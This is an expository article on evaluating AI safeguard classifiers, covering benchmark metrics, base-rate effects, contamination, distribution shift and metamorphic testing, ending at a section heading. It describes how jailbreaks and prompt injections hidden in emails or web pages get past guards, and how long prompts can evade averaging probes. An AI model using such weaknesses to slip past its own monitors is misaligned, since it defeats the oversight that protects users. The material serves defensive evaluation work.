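# Testing whether AI safeguard classifiers behave consistently beyond their benchmark items

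## What does a safeguard classifier do, and what does its benchmark score measure?

A safeguard classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed under a safety policy, the written rules that define unsafe content. It is also called a guard model, guardrail or moderation model. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use these classifiers alongside the main language model, for cases where the main model's own training fails to make it refuse. Based on the classifier's label, the surrounding software blocks the text, logs it or sends it on for a closer check. Developers usually support a new classifier with its score on a fixed set of labelled test items, and outsiders often have no other evidence of how well it works.

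### Where the classifier sits and how it works

An input guard reads the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. An output guard reads the model's answer before it reaches the user. The two jobs differ because a harmless prompt can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. A classifier can also read the prompt and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that checks each stretch of an answer against the whole conversation while the main model is still writing, because some answers look harmless without the question. For AI agents, which act through software tools, a guard can also run a check just before an action. inclusionAI's *SingGuard-NSFA-2B-GGUF*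 is a small guard model for such agents.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for fine-tuned guard models, which are language models trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Inan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 13,997 prompts and answers that Meta's in-house red team had labelled by hand. Each input to the classifier contains the policy categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as a score. The amount of training data varies widely among later guards. A table in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists 10,500 training samples for Google's ShieldGemma, 86,759 for WildGuard and 1.91 million for PolyGuard.

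A developer can also skip the special training and give a general-purpose model the policy in its prompt. The policy is then easy to change, but every check requires a full run of a large model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that combine these approaches. OpenAI fine-tuned them to reason from whatever policy a developer supplies at run time. This flexibility seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks.

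The cheapest classifiers do not take text as input at all. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a prompt. The main model produces these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one multiplies the activation vector x of each token (a word or piece of a word) by a learned weight vector w, averages the results over the n tokens of the prompt, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ:

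s = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

Developers often chain a classifier that takes little compute with one that takes more. When Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide. In a similar chain at Anthropic, the first stage passed about a tenth of the traffic to the second. Chaining complicates testing because two wordings of the same request may go to different classifiers.

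### From a score to a verdict

The classifier flags an item when its score s is above a threshold and lets it pass otherwise. With a lower threshold, it catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, and the false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags.

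Benchmarks more often report recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flags that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + misses)

Suppose a classifier that catches 90% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones is run first on a balanced benchmark of 2,000 items, then on a million messages of which 1,000 are harmful.

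| | Balanced benchmark | One million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (caught) | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful, passed (misses) | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | 10 | 9,990 |
| Harmless, passed | 990 | 989,010 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

On the million messages, the classifier raises 10,890 flags, of which about 8% are right and the rest fall on people who did nothing wrong. The classifier and its error rates are the same in both columns, and only the number of harmless items differs. The problem does not show up on a balanced benchmark because 1% of a thousand harmless items is only ten false alarms. For half the flags on the million messages to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.09%. A benchmark with a thousand harmless items is too small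 to measure a rate that low, since it would produce about one false alarm on average.

This is why developers of deployed systems set thresholds on ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

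The gap between those two weights for false alarms reflects how much a false-alarm rate depends on which harmless items are tested. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same classifier prompt throughout, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14% of the hard negatives. A single false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which harmless items it covers.

Some papers average over all thresholds instead of choosing one, although users use the classifier at only one particular threshold. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, both measure how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. Neither depends on calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9, for example, corresponds to a 90% chance of harm.

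### What a held-out score licenses

A held-out set consists of test items that the developers kept out of training, usually from the same source as the training items. In a typical case, Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, generated answers with a Llama model, and had the red team label the prompts and answers. They then randomly assigned three quarters of the data to training and one quarter to testing. The classifier reached an AUPRC of 0.945 on the test prompts.

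A random split makes the test set resemble the training set in nearly every respect, including topics, phrasing, annotator habits and policy. The score therefore supports a claim about further items from the same source, labelled by the same people under the same rules, but not about text from elsewhere. Even the narrower claim holds only if the training data contains no test items or close variants of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that current guards may have this kind of contamination.

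Inan and colleagues also tested Llama Guard on outside datasets, where its AUPRC was 0.847 on a moderation set from OpenAI and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo. Not all of the drop to 0.626 should be read as weakness. ToxicChat has its own definition of toxicity, and only about 7% of its test prompts are toxic, whereas 48% of the prompts in Llama Guard's own data are unsafe. Random guessing earns an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items, so it would score about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.48 on Llama Guard's own data. Llama Guard still beat both rival services in the comparison on ToxicChat. Because the text, policy and base rate all differ between datasets, the published scores can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

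The DeepMind probes are a cleaner example, because miss rates do not depend on the base rate and the threshold stayed fixed throughout. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on short attacks and on very long prompts that contained a harmful request among large amounts of program code. The simple averaging probe missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. Its score is a mean over all tokens, so a few harmful tokens hardly change it in a very long prompt. The long prompts used a separate set of harmful requests, so the comparison is not exact, but such a large gap is unlikely to have another explanation. A redesigned probe, which takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 3.0% of the long ones, also without long prompts in training. Tests on short attacks alone would have made the averaging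 probe look decent and the redesigned one only somewhat better.

### GuardBench and the limits of a bigger list

Pooling many datasets gives a benchmark broader coverage than a single held-out set. GuardBench, which Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre introduced in 2024, combines 40 datasets and ranks guard models by F1. As of 2025, IBM held the top three places on the GuardBench leaderboard, with Granite Guardian 3.1 8B at 86.38 out of 100, Granite Guardian 3.0 8B at 85.51 and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B at 84.78. The leaderboard launched that year, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, and it doesn't include newer guards such as Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard.

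The headline score is an unweighted average of six columns: English prompts, English conversations with answers, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Prompts make up five-sixths of the score, and languages other than English make up two-thirds. The guard MD-Judge scores about 86 on both English columns, close to the leaders, but averages 74 because it scores between 66 and 72 in the other languages. ShieldGemma 9B scores 77 on English prompts and 61 on English conversations with answers. A company that wants a guard only for English outputs would rank the guards differently from the same data.

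The choice of measure matters as much. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* ranks guards by recall on four pooled datasets and puts Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters, first at 84%. The larger Llama Guard (12 billion) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) are among the models that miss up to 75% of the unsafe content. A classifier that flags everything gets perfect recall, so this ranking is no more reliable than one by F1. The benchmark also counts profanity and health misinformation as unsafe, so some of the misses may be text that a guard's own policy allows.

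An F1 score averaged across datasets still depends on the base rate of harmful prompts in each one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* gives equal weight to WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. It was made in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those compared. XSTest is a hand-written set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the safe ones contain alarming words. A classifier that caught 90% of harmful items and flagged 5% of harmless ones on every set would get an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest but 0.70 on ToxicChat, only because harmful prompts are rarer in ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) separately, and says that the field has no common standard. The software behind *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, treats two scores as comparable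 only when, among other conditions, they come from the same revision of the same dataset.

A pool of 40 datasets supports a broader claim than a single dataset does, but that claim still covers only further items drawn from the same 40 sources in the same proportions.

### Meaning, or what tends to come with it

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that on many public safety datasets, the label can be predicted from the words alone. On several of them, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model came close to a perfect AUROC after just 32 labelled examples. If certain words occur mostly in the harmful items, a classifier that has learned those words will score as well as one that has learned what makes a request harmful. Held-out items from the same source have the same word pattern, so testing on them cannot show which of the two a classifier has learned, and adding more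 datasets of the usual kind does not solve this problem.

Wu and Wei therefore built new datasets from minimal pairs, two examples with opposite labels that share all their text except the part that decides the label. For example, a harmful request asks which home printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless counterpart asks the same about stage money. While generating the pairs, they also tracked words that kept appearing under only one label and had later pairs use those words under the other. Shortcuts are still hard to remove completely. In their set of true and false statements, spelling revealed some answers about people's given names, and a classifier shown each statement without its counterpart reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the statements about names, where 0.5 is chance.

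Two safeguard classifiers can have the same F1 score on a benchmark even if one's verdicts follow the meaning of the input and the other's follow features that happen to accompany harm in the test items. To tell them apart, testers must change the inputs in controlled ways, some that preserve the correct label and some that reverse it, and measure how often the verdict changes, known as the flip rate.

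## How far do scores fall on new prompts, and why?

Writing entirely new prompts and checking whether the benchmark score holds is a simpler test than controlled editing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Richard Young, University of Nevada, Las Vegas, November 2025) tests ten open guard models this way. The guard that did best on the public benchmarks scored 57 points lower on the new prompts. For some of the other guards, though, the reported fall is mostly an artefact of how many harmful items each set contains.

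### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public sources: a benchmark of plainly worded requests (JailbreakBench), two collections of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules), and ordinary conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, and most of them present a request as part of a job, a research project or a personal emergency. Each guard classified each prompt once. Young measured accuracy as the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, on which the guard gave the expected verdict.

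All nine guards in Young's comparison did worse on new prompts than on public ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest fall, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that guards should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may suit deployments likely to face novel attacks, despite their lower overall accuracy.

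Granite's steadiness is partly a result of how its outputs were scored. The guard gave the expected verdict on only 49.9% of harmful prompts but let just 12.5% through, so the remaining 38% or so of its outputs must have contained no readable verdict and counted as errors. In about 11% of cases the guard answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of labelling it, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did the same in 13.6%. In practice, Granite stops most harmful prompts if the surrounding software blocks prompts that get no verdict, but misses about half if the software lets them through.

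### How much of the fall is class mix?

About 93% of the new prompts are labelled harmful, against about 62% of the public ones. Accuracy depends on that share. If h is the harmful share of a test set, then

accuracy = h × recall + (1 − h) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in the study and correctly passed 97.3% of the harmless ones. If those rates stayed fixed, its accuracy would be 51% on a set that is 62% harmful and 27% on a set that is 93% harmful. The larger share of harmful prompts would alone lower its accuracy by 24 points, close to the 26-point fall that Young reports.

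Comparing only harmful prompts is fairer. Young does not report separate catch rates for public and new harmful prompts, so the last three columns below are estimates calculated from the paper's tables. The test set has 935 harmful prompts (135 new, 800 public) and 510 harmless ones (10 new, 500 public). Llama Guard 3 8B caught 204 harmful prompts in all and classified 36 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If it correctly allowed all ten harmless new prompts, it caught 26 of the 135 harmful new ones (19.3%) and 178 of the 800 harmful public ones (22.3%).

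| Guard | Reported fall in accuracy (points) | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught | Fall within the harmful class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 3.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 50.6% | 45.9% | 4.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 33.5% | 24.4% | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 | 59.4% | 47.4% | 12.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 38.6 | 48.8% | 22.2% | 26.5 |
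| Nemotron Safety 8B | 40.6 | 49.3% | 18.5% | 30.7 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 82.9% | 43.0% | 39.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 | 84.9% | 37.0% | 47.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 | 91.0% | 28.9% | 62.1 |

The assumption about the ten harmless prompts has little effect on the large falls. If Qwen3Guard had wrongly flagged all ten, its fall would still be about 53 points. But if Llama Guard 3 8B had done so, its 3-point fall would become a rise of about 6 points. The paper's list of sources includes 100 more harmless prompts than its totals do. The calculation uses the totals, which reproduce the published accuracy on the public prompts for most of the guards.

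Class mix therefore explains nearly all of the fall for Llama Guard 3 8B, about two thirds of it for ShieldGemma 9B and none of it for Qwen3Guard. In the reworked figures, a small fall also looks less like a sign of a good classifier. Llama Guard 3 8B's score had little room to fall because the model already missed almost four fifths of the public harmful prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B caught the most new harmful prompts, but each wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B's score fell by 40 points, yet it caught nearly as many new harmful prompts as those two and wrongly flagged only 12% of the harmless ones.

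A lopsided test set can also make a useless classifier look good. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tests a Polish safeguard classifier on Gadzi Język, a benchmark of Polish attack prompts. In the portion used for testing, 322 of the 333 items are labelled "crime". A program that labelled every input as crime would get a pooled F1 of 0.910. The paper's classifier scored 0.929, and the rival it was compared with scored 0.903.

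### What the new prompts ask for

With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8.2 points either way, so the recalculated drops for Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B could be due to chance. Guards got 96.8% of the verdicts wrong on requests presented as corporate business, but that category has only 28 prompts, and several others have ten each. Young also acknowledges that the prompts, which were written for the study, may favour styles of attack that were expected to succeed.

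The labels are a bigger problem, because each guard was trained on its own developer's rules, and under those rules some of the "misses" would be correct verdicts. One prompt in the harmful group comes from a customer who missed a shop's return deadline because of a death in the family and asks for a refund. A shop might want its customer-service bot to refuse, but a guard whose policy covers violence, weapons and self-harm would be right not to flag the request. Another prompt asks which household chemicals people should never mix. The paper's example of what guards fail to catch is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied the study's rules consistently.

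### Seven templates

Young also tested whether the guards' results depend on the prompt template, the fixed instructions that surround the text to be classified. Five guards classified all 1,445 prompts with each of seven templates, six from existing guard families and one generic.

| Guard | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
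| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

ShieldGemma 2B scored lowest with the generic template and highest with one written for a different guard, six points above its score with its own template. The ranges at the top of the table are hardly distinguishable from noise. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% in the main test and 63.2% in this one, using its own template both times, so scores can differ by nearly a point even when the template stays the same.

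Qwen3Guard's score fell the most on the new prompts, so it is hard to accept Young's view that its stability across templates is a sign that it has learned general safety concepts. A guard's verdicts can be unaffected by the instructions around a prompt and still depend heavily on how the prompt itself is written. Total accuracy is also an imprecise measure of stability, because it stays the same when a new template corrects fifty verdicts and makes fifty others wrong.

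### Four causes of a fall

A fall in scores within the harmful class still has at least four possible causes, which call for different remedies. First, the training data may have contained test items, in which case the old score was too high. Second, the training data may have covered only a narrow range of prompt styles, so the classifier recognises a harmful request in one form and misses it in others. Third, the new prompts may involve harms that the classifier's policy does not cover. Fourth, the new items may be harder, or informed people may disagree about their labels.

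| Cause | Observations that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Contamination | The classifier does worse on fresh items of the same style, difficulty and policy as the public ones. Retraining it without the overlapping items lowers its public score. |
| Narrow prompt style in training | With no overlap in the data, the classifier flags a request in a familiar style and misses the same request in an unfamiliar one. |
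| Harms outside the policy | Misses cluster in categories that the policy leaves out, and become rarer once the policy includes them. |
| Harder or disputed items | Classifiers with clean training data fall as well, and human annotators make more mistakes or disagree more often. |

Young suggests contamination as an explanation for Qwen3Guard's fall but says the gap cannot prove it. The guards got between 9% and 28% of verdicts wrong on JailbreakBench's direct requests, depending on the category, but 57% and 55% wrong on the two jailbreak collections. One collection consists of jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, which developers had plenty of time to train on, so publication alone does not make items easy. The more obvious difference is that JailbreakBench states its requests openly, while the jailbreaks hide them in other text.

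Qwen3Guard is an exception to that pattern. By the reworked figures, it caught 728 of the 800 public harmful prompts. The two collections account for 700 of those 800, so it must have caught at least 628 of the 700, or about 90%. The typical guard missed more than half of them. Contamination would produce this result, but so would training on many other jailbreaks in a similar style, and accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

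### Falls caused by style

Score differences of this kind also appear when the test items are kept out of training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on a language model's activations to detect attacks. The AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pool into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. With the same type of probe and the same language model, the AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after training on the other 17. Across four language models, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

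Much of the drop comes from how developers assemble prompt datasets. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 17 remained. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for those eleven, knowing the dataset is enough to know the label. A probe could learn to treat text formatted like an office email as harmless and text formatted like a particular jailbreak collection as malicious. The prompts contained enough information for this, since a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy.

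To find out which learned features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. For each feature j, let w_j be its weight in the probe trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing from training. The retention score is the worst case over all datasets:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

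A feature with a score near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A score near 0 means the feature was useful only because of one dataset, and a negative score means its weight changed sign. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were dataset shortcuts of this kind. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the samples and balancing the classes, but none closed the gap.

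Style explains only part of the fall. Leaving out a dataset may also remove a type of attack that no other dataset contains. Near-duplicates within a dataset may inflate the cross-validation score, which would be a mild form of contamination. The 0.912 figure also pools scores from separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. Accuracy on individual datasets is not affected by this difference in scales, and it was 1 to 25 points lower on the six datasets that come with an official test set.

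A smaller experiment keeps the test set fixed and changes only the training dataset. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-GUARD, a guard design built on Llama 3.1 8B. The developers trained one version on each of three public datasets and tested each version on all three. The figures are F1 scores for the unsafe class, averaged over three training runs.

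| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

In every column, the version trained on the test's own source scores highest, by 6 to 15 points. Every version in a column is tested on the same items, so class mix and difficulty cannot explain the differences. Familiarity with the source therefore adds several points even when the guard has never seen the test items. But the three datasets also follow different labelling rules, so a version trained on ToxicChat has learned that dataset's definition of toxicity as well as its style.

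### Harm outside the policy

Llama Guard 3 8B is a clearer case of a mismatch with the policy. This classifier was built to recognise harmful text, but Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, used it to check the actions of AI agents. On a hand-made set of tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the permitted actions. Ray also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. There it flagged 54% of the attackers' instructions and 10% of the ordinary tasks.

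The false-alarm rates are nearly equal, so the gap in misses does not come from a stricter threshold on one set. A content policy fits the second task badly because the same instruction to transfer money is harmless if the account holder wrote it and an attack if it came from a stranger's email. Ray gave the guard only the instruction, without the surrounding conversation or tool output, so the input often lacked the fact that made the instruction an attack.

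In a separate experiment, Ray tested whether knowing an instruction's source helps general-purpose models acting as judges. Ray wrote two versions of each of 123 tasks, with exactly the same instruction and tool call. The instruction came from the trusted user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge given only the action cannot distinguish the two versions, so it scores 0.5. When the judges were also given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, one with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with half a billion stayed at 0.5. Training a content classifier on more examples of harmful text would not provide it with the instruction's source.

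AgentDojo contributes only 35 attack instructions, so the 54% has a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 70%, and the hand-made set has only 60 actions in total. As further evidence that the policy is at fault, Ray reports that a panel of models from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with AgentDojo's labels. The models may well have been judging by a different criterion from the one behind the labels, though Ray points out that they could also share a blind spot.

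A policy mismatch can also raise the false-alarm rate. BAN-PL is a collection of posts from a Polish social network, labelled by whether moderators removed them. Górski and colleagues found that Baszta flagged 85.5% of the posts the moderators left up, but only 5.5% of text that was actually safe, at the same thresholds. The posts left up are full of swearing, which violates Baszta's policy but which the moderators tolerated. Another classifier, Sójka, flagged only 23.0% of them. It was trained on crowd-labelled Polish social media, and the crowd presumably drew the line between rude and unacceptable closer to where the moderators did.

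### Contamination on record

Górski and colleagues also give some of the most direct evidence of contamination in safeguard classifiers. Before testing Baszta on six public Polish benchmarks, they searched their own training data for each test item, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. They found 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a carefully annotated benchmark, and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. The developers had loaded both test files into the training pool as ordinary data, and nobody noticed until the search.

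Baszta had trained on most of the items in both the standard and adversarial versions of PL-Guard. On the standard version, it detected unsafe text with an F1 of 0.997 and a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, and it scored no worse on the adversarial version. Comparing the two versions to measure consistency would therefore have made the classifier look perfectly robust. Its developers excluded PL-Guard from their claims. On PolyGuardPrompts, which had no items matching the training data, Baszta's F1 was 0.562 and its false-alarm rate was 35.7%. The difference between the two benchmarks overstates the effect of training on test items, because PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of machine-translated text with noisy labels.

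Some test prompts can leak into training data even when developers try to prevent it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard trained on 464,092 rows of data, which its developers filtered against four test sets of their own. Their audit after training found that 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0, one of those four sets, still overlapped with the training data, including 176 verbatim copies. In a Russian prompt-injection set, 27.1% overlapped. The filter at the stage that supplied most of the data automatically removed a row only if it matched a whole message of at least 40 characters. It flagged near matches for later review but left them in.

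*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. A detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on the paper's own 50-item set and 0.000 on 200 items from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of memorisation, but this is open to doubt because they did not find the 50 items in the detector's training data. They assume some overlap because a language model wrote the items and may have reproduced well-known attacks.

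The two sets may also test different things. The 50-item set contains prompt injections and jailbreaks, whereas JailbreakBench's harmful items ask directly for harmful content without trying to override any instructions. A detector built for injections could let all of them through and still work as intended. The detector's AUROC on JailbreakBench was 0.600, which is poor but above chance, so its F1 of exactly zero also reflects a threshold that almost none of the items reached. Flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.667, because half of the items are harmful. The contamination explanation also fits poorly with the use of JailbreakBench as the unseen set here, because it was among the familiar public sets in Young's study.

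### What an overlap check can find

Developers check for contamination by comparing test items with training data, and the result depends on the matching method. Górski and colleagues used exact matching, the strictest method. It produces almost no false matches, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed. The researchers note that their search rules out only identical text and could miss near-duplicates from the same original source.

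An n-gram check looks for shared runs of n consecutive words, and its result depends largely on the choice of n. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports such a check for an agent guard, with n at 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 13. Short runs overlapped noticeably, mostly because they were common English phrases. The overlap was zero at ten words, and the developers concluded there was no sign of verbatim leakage.

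That conclusion is reasonable for long texts, but many safety prompts are short. A check for ten-word matches cannot find a nine-word prompt, even if the training data contains an identical copy. In a 20-word prompt, replacing the seventh and fourteenth words leaves no unchanged run longer than six. Rephrased test items get past n-gram filters in practice too. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased test items reached the level of GPT-4, a much stronger model, on those tests.

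Embedding checks can catch test items that paraphrase training items. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), which approaches 1 as their directions align. For each test item, the developer finds the highest cosine similarity to any training item. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that for at least 99.7% of its test instructions, no training instruction had a similarity of 0.90 or more. Similarity was higher when the comparison included descriptions of the software tools, because many tools resemble one another.

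High similarity does not prove a leak, since two unrelated requests about the same poison may score as similar. It can also mislead for contrast pairs, which look alike but have opposite correct labels. The choice of threshold is a matter of judgement, and a threshold of 0.90 will give a different count from one of 0.80. A report of "no overlap found" should therefore state the method and its settings.

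None of these checks shows whether an overlap affected the score. To find out, the developer has to retrain the classifier without the overlapping examples. StepGuard's developers removed every training example that used a tool with a similarity above 0.90 to one in the benchmarks, retrained the guard, and saw no systematic drop in its scores. This is much stronger evidence than a similarity count, at least for overlap between tools.

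Outsiders usually have neither the training data nor the means to retrain. Some methods use the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which tend to be unusually high for text it was trained on. These methods work best for verbatim copies and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), less well for altered ones. They also need these probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting a negative result as specific to the method and access available, not as proof that the training data was clean.

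Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of leak, and keeping a test set private prevents only the direct kind, in which the items themselves reach the training data. It does not help if the developer trained on the documents used to write the items, or if the items are new but follow a pattern that appears thousands of times in the training data. For a safeguard classifier, this last kind is hard to distinguish from a narrow prompt style, because in both cases the classifier has learned the template.

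An outsider's best remaining option is to write a new test set that matches the old one as closely as possible. Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, by writing GSM1K in the same style and at the same difficulty. Ulurmak and Kurban report that some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while several versions of the Phi and Mistral models did clearly worse on the new one. The gap tended to be larger for models whose word probabilities also suggested that they had seen the old problems. Because the two sets were matched in style and difficulty, contamination is the leading explanation for the gap, though not the only one.

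Young's 145 prompts differ from the public ones in style, class mix and probably policy, so they cannot show whether contamination caused Qwen3Guard's score to fall. New requests written to JailbreakBench's specification, together with new jailbreaks of the kinds in the two public collections, could help show this. If Qwen3Guard also caught about 90% of those, contamination would be an unlikely reason for the fall, and researchers could turn to the wording and labels of Young's prompts.

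## How is consistency measured?

Testers can edit existing test items instead of writing new ones. They change one feature at a time and compare the classifier's verdict on the original, called the seed item, with its verdict on each edited copy, called a variant.

### Tests that compare two outputs

The method comes from software testing. Testers normally check a program's output against the correct answer, but for some programs the correct answer is hard to work out. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes running such a program again on a related input and checking a relation that must hold between the two outputs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, since it is hard to confirm that a path through a large network is the shortest. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must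 equal the shortest distance from B to A, so different answers reveal a bug. Equal answers don't prove that the program is correct, because both can be wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool for writing tests. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the correct verdict, and counts every changed prediction as a failure. In tests on tweets about airlines, Google's sentiment service changed its prediction 20.8% of the time when only a place name changed. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect, and counts predictions that do not respond as they should. When the researchers added a negative sentence such as "You are lame", the service rated 34.6% of the tweets as clearly more positive. Neither test requires labeled inputs, so a company can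 run both on ordinary traffic.

For a safeguard classifier, correcting the spelling of a request would be an invariance test. Turning a request about forged banknotes into one about stage money, as in Wu and Wei's minimal pairs, would be a directional test because it changes the correct label.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test items, usually ones that reverse the correct label. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, which a model passes only if it gets every item right. On film reviews, a model based on BERT, a widely used language model at the time, scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions. It got both reviews right in 77.8% of the pairs. People did almost as well on the edited reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%).

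Gardner and colleagues advise experts to write the edits without looking at any model's output, since the contrast set would otherwise target that model's weaknesses. They also point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can label every input close to the original.

### Metamorphic testing of content moderation

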